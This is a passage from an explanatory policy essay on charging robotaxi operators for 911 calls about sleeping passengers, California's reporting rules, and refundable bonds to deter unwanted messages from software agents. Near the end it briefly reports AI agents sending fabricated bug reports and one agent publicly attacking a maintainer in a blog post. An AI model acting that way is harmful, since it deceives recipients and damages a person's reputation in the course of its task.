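|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per call | $20,000 | $4,400 | $200 |
| 0.2 cents per mile | $20,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| $400 for each call above 50 | $20,000 | Nothing | $400 above the allowance, nothing below it |

The tax per mile doesn't discourage the operator from calling 911, but it also gives the operator no reason to develop the check. The other two charges reward the operator for making fewer calls, whether it does so by waking passengers or by ignoring them. As with an attention budget, a city can reduce the incentive to ignore passengers by counting every response to an unresponsive passenger, no matter who called.

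A proposal in Washington, D.C. combines permit fees with a per-mile tax on robotaxis. Permit fees suit costs that don't depend on the number of incidents, such as training and planning. In the invented figures used earlier, training cost far more than Austin's sleeper calls, so a fixed fee might recover more of the burden than a charge per call. A mileage tax is easy to collect and grows with the fleet. But it would compensate the city for routine work only if the money went to the departments that do that work rather than into the general budget.

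Whether such taxes would push riders back into private cars depends on the rate. At 0.2 cents a mile, a five-mile ride would cost one cent more, too little for riders to notice. A much higher tax might be reasonable for congestion or road wear, but a city shouldn't use sleeping passengers to justify it.

Combining these measures would probably work best. A permit fee could pay for training, and a charge on avoidable responses above a small allowance could give operators a reason to improve. The duty to send technicians would still matter most, because a fire department paid $200 for a call loses its crew for half an hour anyway.

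### Numbers the companies will have to publish

All of these charges depend on a reliable count. California's new DMV regulations require companies to report when their cars become immobilised and how many miles they drive. From July 2028, SB 1246 will also require records of how quickly technicians respond and how companies handle obstructions, emergencies and officials' requests. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer every quarter.

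The industry says it already has enough reporting to do, and the transportation committee agreed that an earlier draft duplicated much of the DMV's new rules. But the response times are new, and a city would need them to show that a company keeps leaving the work to others. If the public also had mileage figures, it could compare companies of different sizes.

The reports may still miss the most common cases, because the law lists requests that officials make to the company but not calls that the company makes to 911. A call about a sleeping passenger might be reported as an emergency event or not at all. The law also doesn't require companies to report how many firefighters came or how long they stayed, which the companies often wouldn't know. The DMV could improve the figures by asking companies for the time of every 911 call they make, so that cities could match the calls with their dispatch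 records.

Publishing the numbers compensates no one, and it reduces the work only if a bad number embarrasses a company or prompts a regulator to act. But it costs little and would show whether the charges are worth collecting.

### Passers-by and people who get agents' messages

SB 1246 gives passers-by some protection because it requires a technician to come even if nobody calls 911. It doesn't pay them for lost time, which is sensible because a claim for three minutes would take longer than that to process. Delivery robots probably fall outside the law because they travel mostly on pavements. A city could set similar conditions in permits for these robots, such as a visible phone number and a time limit for removing a stuck robot, with a much shorter limit if it blocks a dropped kerb.

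The robotaxi rules don't help a supplier or volunteer who gets messages from a software agent. The main American law on unwanted email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, covers commercial messages, so it does little about a fabricated bug report or an unwanted thank-you letter. It also doesn't let ordinary recipients sue.

Economists have long suggested charging for such messages. The simplest version is postage, a fee for each message sent. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable alternative in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). A stranger puts up a small bond to send a message. The recipient reads the message, then returns the money or keeps it.

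In the earlier email example, a message cost an agent c = $0.01, a success earned G = $10, and a share p of messages succeeded. Suppose the agent also has to put up a bond of B = $1, and recipients return it only when the message succeeds:

1. On average, the sender gains pG and loses c + (1−p)B.
2. Sending pays only if pG is greater than c + (1−p)B, which means p must be greater than (c + B)/(G + B).
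3. With these numbers, p must be greater than 1.01/11, or about 9%.

The bond cuts the number of messages the agent can profitably send for each success from 1,000 to about 11. The reading time for each success falls from 8 hours 20 minutes to about five and a half minutes. The recipients of the ten or so failed messages also keep about $10 between them.

Postage of $1 would cut the number of messages about as much, but it would charge careful senders the same as careless ones. A sender whose messages are useful 80% of the time would pay $1 per message with postage, but an average of 20 cents with a bond. Postage would also go to whoever runs the mail system, while a forfeited bond would go to the recipient who read the message.

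Loder and colleagues argue that a bond can do better than a perfect spam filter. A filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not read, including those whose sender would pay enough to make reading worthwhile.

Email still doesn't work this way, for good reasons. Recipients could keep the bond even when they liked the message. Every mail system would need a way to handle small payments, and few people would join until others had. A student who finds a real security flaw might not have a payment card, or might not trust a stranger to return the money. Public offices would struggle to demand a deposit from everyone who writes to them, though they could charge for the third faulty version of the same application.

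Bonds are more practical where one organisation controls the inbox. A bug-reporting platform could require a deposit from new accounts and waive it for people with a good record. LinkedIn has a related system for paid messages to strangers. The sender gets a credit back if the recipient replies, but the recipient gets nothing for reading a bad message.

A deposit would also help trace operators who are hard to find, because it leaves a payment record. Such a record could have led the platform to a person or company responsible for the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, though it wouldn't have stopped the post.
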